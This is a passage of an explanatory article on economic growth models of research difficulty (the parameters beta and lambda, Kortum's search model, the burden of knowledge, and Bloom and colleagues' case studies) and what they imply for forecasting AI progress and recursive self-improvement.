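# Rising research difficulty and the inputs needed to keep AI progress on trend

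## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Researchers often summarize progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with a capability trendline, a curve fitted to some measure of what AI systems can do over time. The curve is usually exponential, so it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Forecasters commonly extend these lines to predict future capabilities. The inputs to AI development have also grown exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

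The claim connects these two facts. If each advance takes more research than the last, then the line has stayed straight because the inputs kept growing, and anyone who extends it by five years is assuming five more years of growth in the inputs. Nobody can check this from the line alone, because a technology that improves by a fixed percentage a year with a constant research staff produces the same chart as one that must triple its research budget every year to improve at the same rate. The charts differ only once the budget stops tripling and the second technology improves more slowly.

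"Compute" means a quantity of calculation. Training compute goes into models that a company keeps and uses. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly in runs whose models are discarded. Inference compute runs finished models, including models that do research themselves. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, describes how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the old level with a third of the compute, A has tripled. One simple gauge, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A.

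Two measures of capability recur in this debate. The evaluation organization METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into one score. Charts of the ECI use an ordinary axis, but the same problem arises. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

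A company can buy training compute directly, but gains in A have to come from research. The argument about rising difficulty is therefore mostly about how much research the next gain in A will take.

### The law of motion

Economists ran into this question decades ago. In the growth model that Paul Romer proposed in 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant staff yields constant percentage growth forever, and doubling the staff doubles the growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, and modified Romer's equation to fit. In a common notation the modified law reads:

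dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how much the technology improves per unit of time. R is research effort. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues build R from human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each input's growth rate by its share of research spending. If a company spent 40 percent of its research budget on staff that doubled every year and 60 percent on compute that tripled, its research effort would grow about 2.5-fold a year. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units used.

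The duplication parameter λ (lambda) accounts for researchers who work at the same time and partly repeat each other's work. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research costs across the American economy, kept λ at 1 for its main results, partly because economists do not agree on a value. Bloom and his colleagues also suspected that duplication matters more when research doubles within a single year than when it expands gradually. Research at AI companies has grown at a pace much closer to doubling within a year, so a λ that fits an older industry may be too high for them.

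The difficulty parameter β (beta) is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0 and λ = 1 this is Romer's case, in which past progress has no effect on future percentage growth. With β above zero, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given effort can buy by 2^β. Absolute gains behave differently. At β = 1 a given effort keeps adding the same absolute amount. Below 1 it adds more each time, though still a shrinking percentage, and above 1 even the absolute additions shrink. Both situations seem to occur. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips and at about 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy. (Some papers write φ in place of 1−β; the equation is the same.)

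### What a straight line costs

Suppose now that g_A is constant, as it must be if A is to follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Taking logarithms of the last equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort pushes the growth rate of the technology up, and accumulated progress pushes it down. For g_A to stay constant the two terms have to cancel, so

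g_R = g_A / r, where r = λ/β

The ratio r is the return to research. Along the steady path, A is proportional to R^r, so r is the number of times the technology doubles when effort doubles. Total past effort and current effort grow at the same rate on this path, so R can measure either one. Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R gives an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives r = 1, but they warn that the method is exact only while growth is steady.

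If A triples every year, it reaches 3^5, or 243, times its starting value after five years. The table assumes λ = 1. For three values of r, it gives the effort needed to stay on this path and the progress that remains if effort is held at its starting level.

| Return to research (r) | Yearly growth in effort to stay on trend | Effort needed after five years | Rise in A over five years with effort frozen |
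|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (β = 0.5) | 1.7-fold | 16-fold | 14-fold |
| 1 (β = 1) | 3-fold | 243-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 0.5 (β = 2) | 9-fold | 59,000-fold | 3.5-fold |

The frozen case is simple to verify for λ = β = 1. The law then reduces to dA/dt = δR, so with R constant the technology gains the same absolute amount every year. If it was initially on a trend of tripling yearly, that gain is ln 3 (about 1.10) times its starting level. After five years, the technology has reached 1 + 5 × 1.10, or about 6.5, times its starting level. In the sixth year it would grow by 17 percent, instead of the old trend's 200 percent. Reaching the 243-fold improvement would take about 220 years.

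A milder slowdown in inputs would slow the growth of A less. If effort kept growing, but by 73 percent a year (half the old rate on a logarithmic scale), A would still rise about 30-fold in five years, and its growth would also settle toward 73 percent a year.

The frozen column depends only on β, while the effort needed to stay on trend depends on both λ and β. With λ = β = 0.5, r is still 1 and staying on trend still takes 243 times the effort, but freezing the effort leaves a 14-fold rise instead of a 6.5-fold one. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict how sharply a field would slow under a budget freeze.

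A spending freeze reduces the growth of effective compute more than that of A alone, because it stops the growth of training compute and also slows gains in A. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year while A tripled, effective compute would have been on course to grow twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold in five years. With training compute and research effort both frozen, and λ = β = 1, the only gain over those five years is the 6.5-fold rise in A. At the ECI slope above, and if gains in A raise the index as much as equal gains in compute, the index would rise about 12 points instead of 81.

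### Three statements that sound alike

People who discuss this arithmetic often conflate three claims: that ideas are getting harder to find, that progress will slow when inputs stop growing, and that AI could not sustain its own progress. The law of motion shows that these claims are true under different conditions.

"Ideas are getting harder to find" means that β is above zero. Steady exponential growth is still possible if research effort grows fast enough. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold while density kept doubling roughly every two years. They call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. Someone can accept a large β for AI and still expect the trend to hold if they think companies will keep finding the money for more research.

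If β is positive and research effort comes from outside the technology, from people and purchased chips, then progress slows when inputs stop growing. It doesn't stop, though. With constant effort, A^β keeps rising linearly, and the equation sets no upper limit on it.

Whether AI could sustain its own progress is a question about r. In the simplest model, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, c. Research effort is then c · A, since software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same machines. (A here has to mean efficiency in running models, which need not move in step with efficiency in training them.) Substituting c · A for R gives

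g_A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows toward zero. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up this way without growth in outside inputs.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with A again starting at the pace that would triple it in a year. Ideas are getting harder to find, since β is positive. But each doubling of A doubles the research effort while difficulty rises only 1.41-fold, so every doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The first takes a little over six months. The model implies infinitely many doublings within 22 months, so at least one of its assumptions would have to fail before then. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the return is 0.5 and growth slows. Progress that cannot sustain itself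 can still be substantial, however. In this case A rises 14-fold in five years, compared with 6.5-fold if the AI systems' improvements did not feed back into research.

The threshold of 1 comes from this model and changes with its assumptions. Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI also points out that research uses experimental compute, which better software may not replace, and that if it doesn't, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities, the response of research effort to AI capability and the response of capability to A, and require the product to exceed 1.

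### Harder on which scale?

All of this counts progress in percentages, and the conclusion depends heavily on that choice. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, a short online note on a draft of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, found it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the baseline. Chip density had by then doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The draft put the rise in researchers per doubling at 25-fold, which Bloom and colleagues later revised to 18. DeLong was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density took 25 times as many people as going from one to two times. In a second note, *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) granted that innovation was getting harder in the specification Bloom and colleagues had adopted, but asked why that should be the benchmark.

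In the tripling example with λ = β = 1, a unit of research effort adds the same absolute amount to A in the fifth year as in the first, so research is exactly as hard as before if progress is measured in absolute gains. But research productivity has fallen 243-fold if it is measured as the growth rate per unit of effort. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues made the same comparison using real chip data in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They found that between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold when measured by percentage growth but rose 64,197-fold when measured by transistors added.

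Bloom and colleagues call their unit of ideas "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They did have some evidence for the definition, since patent counts for most of the twentieth century are consistent with each idea raising productivity by a roughly constant percentage.

Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues choose the unit of output. In the medical case studies, where life expectancy has risen by roughly constant amounts, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that if the unit follows the shape of past progress, the measured flow of ideas is roughly constant by construction, and research productivity must fall wherever the number of researchers has risen. This is a strong criticism of the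 statement that "ideas are getting harder to find". It weakens the claim about trendlines much less, because a forecaster who extends a historical trend has already chosen its shape as the baseline and needs to know whether keeping to that shape has taken more and more effort.

Changing the scale also doesn't change what the law predicts. In the example, A rises 6.5-fold with effort held constant, whether one plots A, its logarithm or its square root, and the forecast doesn't depend on the word "harder". DeLong's objection is best taken as a warning against reading falling research productivity as a sign that researchers have become worse or that a field is running out of ideas, since neither has happened in the example.

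Economists still disagree about whether growth is naturally exponential, even for the economy as a whole. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence that US productivity grows by increments that do not scale with its level, and that international productivity series fit the same pattern.

Choosing a scale is harder for AI than for chips, because capability has no natural unit comparable to a transistor count. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI. On that definition, a 1 percent rise in compute raises capability by about 6.5 percent, but they note that this figure depends on the definition. Another definition would change both the figure and how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the two changes would offset each other, leaving the product of the two quantities the same.

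## Theories of why discoveries become more expensive

The parameters β and λ describe rising difficulty and duplication but do not explain them. Economists have proposed several mechanisms. Some come from the limits of human researchers, who take decades to train and cannot copy their training to others. Others come from the technology itself and would slow down human and AI researchers alike.

### Searching for a new record

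The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Developers can make each of these improvements only once.

The economist Samuel Kortum formalized this intuition in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, each research idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques of varying quality. A draw improves technology only if it beats the best technique found so far.

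Suppose researchers have made 1,000 draws. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a record is 1 in 1,000. For the tenth draw, the chance was 1 in 10. The expected number of records after I draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I, or roughly ln(I) + 0.58, which is about 5 records after 100 draws, 7.5 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. Records become rarer even though the researchers are as good as ever, and this holds for any continuous distribution.

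How much each record improves on the last depends on how common extremely good techniques are (the distribution's upper tail). In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) proves a general rule that after K draws, the best technique's quality is close to the level that a single draw has a 1-in-K chance of exceeding. The table applies this rule to a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding quality q is 1/q², and to an exponential distribution, where the chance is e^(−q), which shrinks much faster as q rises.

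| Total draws | Best technique, Pareto tail | Best technique, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 18.4 |

Each doubling of quality quadruples the total number of draws needed with the Pareto tail but squares it with the exponential tail. In the exponential case, doubling quality from 4.6 to 9.2 raises the total to 10,000 draws, and doubling it again to 18.4 raises the total to 100 million.

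In the Pareto case, the chance that a draw exceeds q is q^(−θ), so the best technique grows as K^(1/θ). This is the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = θ. In the exponential case, β is not constant. There, 1 percent more total draws K raises quality by 1/ln(K) percent, which falls from 0.22 percent after 100 draws to 0.07 percent after a million. Anyone who estimated the return to research early in such a field would overestimate its later progress.

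Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because it fits the historical data. US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. If the number of draws grows at a steady percentage rate, records arrive at a steady pace. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), shows that only a Pareto distribution then gives steady percentage growth, because it is the only distribution in which the average record improves on the old technique by the same percentage however good the old technique was.

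This evidence about the tail is indirect. When Kortum matched the model to the growth of research staff and productivity, it predicted that too large a share of the economy's labor would work in research. He could match the actual share by using statistical estimates of how productivity responds to research, but industrial research then explained only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

The search mechanism should apply to AI researchers too. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can make draws a thousand times faster, but they also use up the easy finds a thousand times faster. They could avoid this only by making better draws. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that more capable systems might do so by forming better hypotheses and wasting fewer experiments.

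Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, as the standard growth model assumes. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In terms of the search model, weak researchers may be drawing from a distribution that does not contain the best techniques. If so, running more copies of a less capable AI model would not make up for its lower capability.

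### Discoveries that reopen the search

Discoveries can change what researchers look for next, an important effect that Kortum's model leaves out. Kortum acknowledged this in the 1994 version and suggested letting successful research shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques, but left that for later work.

*Innovation as a search process*, a short note on Kortum's model, shows how much difference such a shift makes. In the Pareto distribution above, where the worst possible technique has quality 1, a new idea has a 1-in-100 chance of beating a technique of quality 10 and a 1-in-400 chance of beating one of quality 20. If reaching 20 also taught researchers enough to stop proposing anything worse than 2, the chance of beating 20 would return to 1 in 100. If the floor always rises in proportion to the best technique, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth,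 which is Romer's case with β = 0.

Better instruments and new fields could both open up new ideas and offset some of the depletion. An estimate of β from historical data therefore measures the net effect. Within a single method, ideas may run out much faster than they do on average across the whole field.

Charles Jones examines how combining existing ideas can also create new openings. Ten ingredients can form 1,024 recipes, and 30 can form about a billion. Most are worthless, but if researchers check every combination, the number of recipes they check doubles with each new ingredient. Even with the unfavorable exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe then rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate, quality does too.

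The two models make different testable predictions. Kortum's implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each a large improvement, while Jones's implies a growing flow of smaller ones. Jones interprets the long-run rise in patents and academic publications as support for the combinatorial model.

However, his result requires researchers to evaluate a number of combinations that doubles with each new ingredient. In AI, testing a combination of training methods can require an expensive experiment. Recombination would therefore help AI researchers most if they could rule out bad combinations without running experiments.

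Making ideas cheaper to combine might also change which ideas people pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that use AI to combine ideas from distant fields. In one simulation, knowledge growth peaks when AI has automated about 70 percent of research and then declines, because firms choose safer combinations of nearby ideas. The turning points depend heavily on the assumptions. The distance between combined ideas peaks at 25 percent automation in one version and at 80 percent in another.

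### The burden of knowledge

Research could become more expensive even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever, because each new generation has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that people respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower field. Specialists then need to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor devised the architecture of the first microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

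Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields, and teams grew. The age figures come from a non-random sample of about 7.5 percent of US inventors. Together, the trends are still hard to explain without a growing burden of knowledge. Longer training should have given inventors broader knowledge if the distance to the frontier had not grown, but they became more specialized.

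Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, yet inventors in almost every field made their first invention at about age 29. Jones reconciles this with the theory through career choice. If one field required much more training for the same income, people would avoid it until the lack of competition made it worthwhile. In equilibrium, everyone gets about the same amount of education, and people in fields with more accumulated knowledge learn a smaller share of it.

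In Jones's equation for long-run growth, the burden of knowledge has the same effect as the depletion of good ideas. In the notation used here, β is the sum of two parts, one for depletion and one for the breadth that researchers lose as they specialize. We can estimate only the sum from data on total effort and total progress. The second part depends on how much narrower knowledge reduces an inventor's output, which the patent trends do not measure.

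*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an online essay, argues that progress often makes old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers once spent their lives mastering the orbits of Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, until Copernicus's model made this unnecessary. Scientists can also use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. A commenter replied that Ptolemy is an extreme case, because students still learn Newton's mechanics after Einstein, and that whoever replaces a theory usually has to master it first. Jones himself lists scientific revolutions that simplify a field as one of two ways to escape the burden, the other being faster growth in new opportunities.

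The essay's other explanation for older researchers and larger teams is the decay of academic institutions. That explanation fits the patent data poorly, because Jones found that teams grew in all seven categories of patent owner, including corporations, and in both US and foreign patents.

The burden of knowledge should weaken more than the other mechanisms when AI systems do the research. A developer trains a model once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. A single system can also be expert in many fields, so it has less need to trade breadth for depth. New findings still have to reach the copies, through further training or through documents they read while working, but both take far less than 29 years. If the burden of knowledge accounts for a good part of β in human research, estimates from older industries will overstate how fast research gets harder for AI systems.

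### Duplication and the limits of parallel work

The problem of parallel work matters more when researchers can be copied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort over a year would produce about 30 times the progress, which implies a λ of about 0.74, rounded in the paper to 0.75.

The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is a decline in average ability, because the most talented people enter research first and expansion brings in weaker ones. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, which is a reason to expect a higher exponent on research effort for AI. If this removes half the gap between 0.75 and 1, the exponent would be 0.875, and 100 times the effort would yield about 56 times the progress.

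But any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell argued in an interview with Epoch AI that this cannot be right, because there is a limit to how much engineers can speed up an assembly line in five minutes, however many a company brings in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with an alternative in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of effort. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is stricter because it sets a hard limit. If a quarter of a job must be done one step at a time, extra workers can make the whole job at most four times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and treats the parts of a task that need new human judgment as the parts extra agents cannot speed up.

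The next table compares the three formulas, ignoring any change in the difficulty of ideas. In all three, raising effort 1 percent above today's level makes progress 0.75 percent faster.

| Effort multiplied by | Speed-up, fixed λ of 0.75 | Speed-up, logarithmic | Speed-up, Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 million | 178,000 | 13 | 4.0 |

It would be hard to distinguish between the formulas using evidence from a field that only doubled its staff, and AI companies may soon expand their research labor by much more than that. Genewein and colleagues point out that the 18-fold rise in chip research took decades. A company with capable AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This would be much faster than any expansion in the data used for existing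 estimates of λ.

Copies also risk duplicating each other's work, because systems with the same training and information may well make the same choices. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents rewrote a software library while sharing their notes and results. Within 13 minutes, two of them separately built the same two features, and neither repeat improved the best score. The first overlap began before either agent could see the other's attempt. The second happened even though one agent had claimed the work in the shared notes, because the other could see the claim only if it reread the right note. This was one incident in a run of 290 attempts, so it is not enough to estimate how much effort duplication usually wastes. The proposed remedy is a coordinating agent that assigns tasks explicitly.

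*MACC* (2026) argues that large groups of agents will waste computation repeating each other's work unless they can share intermediate results and see what the others are exploring.

Trammell attributes the limit on human teams to slow communication between brains, which makes it hard to divide a large project among people who each understand only part of it. AI developers might relieve this by building larger integrated systems instead of adding separate workers. In that case, a constant λ taken from human research would be too pessimistic. Faster thinking would shorten the reasoning steps, but AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments that depend on earlier results.

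### Ceilings

A real technology may have an upper limit, although the law of motion sets none on A. A calculation needs some minimum number of steps, and a process cannot reduce its waste below zero. In Kortum's search model, if techniques are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the expected best after K draws is K/(K+1) of the maximum. That is 90 percent after nine draws and 99 percent after 99. From then on, no amount of research can improve the technology by more than about 1 percent, so even exponential growth in research effort cannot keep the trend going.

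Ceilings apply to AI researchers as much as to humans, because running more copies of an AI cannot uncover a technique that does not exist. When one method reaches its ceiling, researchers can sometimes still make progress toward the same goal by finding a different method with a higher limit.

It is hard to tell from past data whether a ceiling is near. Trammell once thought ideas had been getting harder to find at an increasing rate, and that this might continue until technology reached its limits. In estimates for the distant past, each doubling of population doubled the rate of proportional improvement. This implies a β near zero, compared with about 3 for the modern US economy. He later decided the periods are not comparable, because early growth mostly meant supporting more people, while modern growth mostly means new and better goods.

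He also cited work by James Bessen and a co-author that explains the modern figures without assuming that ideas have become harder to find. They argue that firms increasingly spend research money on displacing each other's products, which adds little to total output. This could distort estimates of β based on economic productivity, but it matters less for algorithmic efficiency, where researchers measure the technical improvement directly.

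MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI training is far from its efficiency ceiling. They cite an estimate that a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and compare it with about 10^29 for a future model that they assume would match a human. Closing this 100,000-fold gap would take about ten and a half years if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. They expect the limit to lie well beyond the brain, which learns from far less data than would be ideal for a network of its size. These figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. They also measure only how much improvement is possible, and β can be high even in a field with plenty of room left to improve.

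## Case studies of chips, crops, medicines and firms

Economists have measured β in several industries, with widely differing results. Bloom and colleagues assembled the best-known set of cases, which they released as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Until then, the main evidence against Romer's model had come from whole economies, where the number of researchers multiplied and growth did not speed up. Romer's defenders replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product might not have changed, and each product might still be improving at a constant rate with a constant staff. Testing this required following individual products and counting the research that went into each.

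### From research budgets to researchers

Most of the records available to Bloom and colleagues show research spending rather than the number of researchers. They divide this spending by the average pay of male US college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired. A budget of $10 million in a year when graduates earn $10,000 counts as 1,000 researchers. A budget of $100 million when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 2,000, even if half of it was spent on machines.

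Dividing research spending by pay partly corrects for talent, since weaker researchers should earn less and so add less to the count. It also keeps general economic growth from creating a false decline in measured research productivity. In Romer's model, the wages of a fixed research staff rise with the economy, so spending adjusted only for consumer prices would climb while the growth rate stayed constant.

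Research productivity is the technology's growth rate divided by this number. If λ is 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A, so β is the ratio of the two rates. The table shows selected results. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve, so effort must double over the same period to keep growth constant. The last column is 1/β.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life (years) | β | Return (r) if λ = 1 |
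|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | none | −0.9 | none |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | 20 | none | none |
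| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | 10 | none | none |
| Sales of US listed firms | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Bloom and colleagues give no β for the medical cases, because they measure progress there in drugs or years of life and β would depend on the unit.

### Moore's law

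The steady doubling of chip density is called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat it as a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014. They measure the input as the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world.

At that pace, density doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years, a roughly three-million-fold rise. Effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. The ratio of the annual growth rates, 35% to 6.8%, is also about 5.

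The estimates of the return here are all well above 1, but they vary with which research is counted. Semiconductor patents made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of its later spending may have had little to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rises only 8-fold, which implies a return of about 7. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise and a return of 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and a return of 2.6, but Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that rise mostly reflects Intel's own growth from a start-up into a very large company. Allowing for duplicated research with a λ of 0.75 would lower the main estimate to just under 4.

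If chipmakers had held their research effort at its 1971 level, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, chip density would still have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, but its growth would have slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent.

The results for the whole economy are very different. Here Bloom and colleagues measure progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. US TFP has grown by about 1.5 percent a year. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall. The β of 3.4 means that doubling research effort raises TFP by less than a third of a doubling. If effort were frozen for 43 years, TFP would rise about 41 percent, compared with 91 percent on trend.

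The return for chips is more than 15 times the return for the economy, but research productivity fell at similar rates in both. The rate of decline is β times the growth rate, which is 0.2 times 35 percent, or 7 percent a year, for chips and 3.4 times 1.5 percent, or about 5 percent a year, for the economy. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only slightly harder, but the doublings came very quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chips attracted so much research because many other industries use them, which made further progress worth its rising cost.

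Ideas are therefore getting harder to find for both chip density and TFP, but this doesn't show which has the higher return. The rate of decline does help to show how soon growth would slow if research effort stopped growing. The growth rate of chip density would then halve in about 15 years, and that of TFP in about 19.

### Crops

Crops make a good test because the product has changed little. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that an ear of corn today is more or less the same as one from 50 years ago. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year.

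Between 1969 and 2009, research on better seeds rose 23-fold for both corn and soybeans, about 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Research productivity fell 52-fold for corn and 19-fold for soybeans. Including research on pesticides and herbicides, which had grown more slowly, reduces those declines to 12-fold and 6-fold, so the estimate for corn differs by a factor of more than four depending on which research is counted.

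Cotton is the exception in the table. On the broader count, cotton research grew only 1.7-fold and its productivity rose. Clancy notes long stretches in which research on cotton and wheat hardly grew while yields kept growing steadily. These stretches are the closest the crop data come to a freeze in research effort, but a slowdown would have been hard to detect. With wheat's β of 3.7 on the broader count, ten years of flat research would cut yield growth from 1.5 percent a year to about 1 percent, and one bad harvest moves yields by much more than that.

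### Medicines and Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars spent on pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backward.

Bloom and colleagues find much the same from 1970 onward. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a fairly steady number of new drugs a year while research effort rose ninefold. By 2007 research productivity had fallen 11-fold, equivalent to halving every 11 years. It then roughly doubled in seven years, recovering to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. The 3.5 percent annual decline in the table averages the steep fall and the partial recovery. A forecast made in 2007 by extending the trend would have missed that recovery.

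Approvals are a crude measure of progress because a minor drug counts as much as a major one. They also depend on what regulators require, and Scannell and his co-authors listed tighter regulation among the likely causes of the decline. When regulators require a longer trial, an approval costs more even if good molecules are as easy to find as ever.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the years of life saved for a disease by multiplying its share of deaths by the years lost per death and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure research effort by counting either all scientific publications on the disease or only those that report clinical trials. In 1985 each cancer trial came with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and 2006, years of life saved per cancer trial fell 4.8-fold, while years saved per cancer publication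 of any kind fell only 1.2-fold. A count of papers is also a weak measure of effort, because it rises if researchers split the same work into more papers.

The cancer figures show a second reversal, at the start of the data. From 1975 to the mid-1980s, research productivity rose substantially for both breast cancer and cancer as a whole. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas may get easier to find before they get harder, at least in some areas.

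### Firms, and other countries

Bloom and colleagues worried that their case studies might be unusual, so they also studied publicly traded US companies. They used growth in sales, employment, market value or revenue per worker as a stand-in for innovation. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and sales growth per researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 percent of these firms and stayed roughly constant at about 4 percent.

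The firm data are the weakest evidence that Bloom and colleagues present. Companies gain sales for many reasons besides innovation, and successful young firms usually slow down as they mature, even if research isn't getting harder. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those cases and set a minimum growth rate of 1 percent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold.

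The decline does not seem to be limited to the United States. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) repeated the firm-level analysis for a broad sample of German firms and for listed Chinese firms. According to Clancy, they found a decline in Germany similar to the American one and a much steeper decline in China. When growth is steady, measured research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, so a country that expands its research very quickly will show a steep decline at almost any value of β. China's steeper decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are scarcer there.

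Clancy also describes a study by Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) of five rich countries between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five, but the results for information services were mixed. In Germany, for example, productivity growth per researcher in that sector was higher in the second decade than in the first.

### Disputes over the inputs

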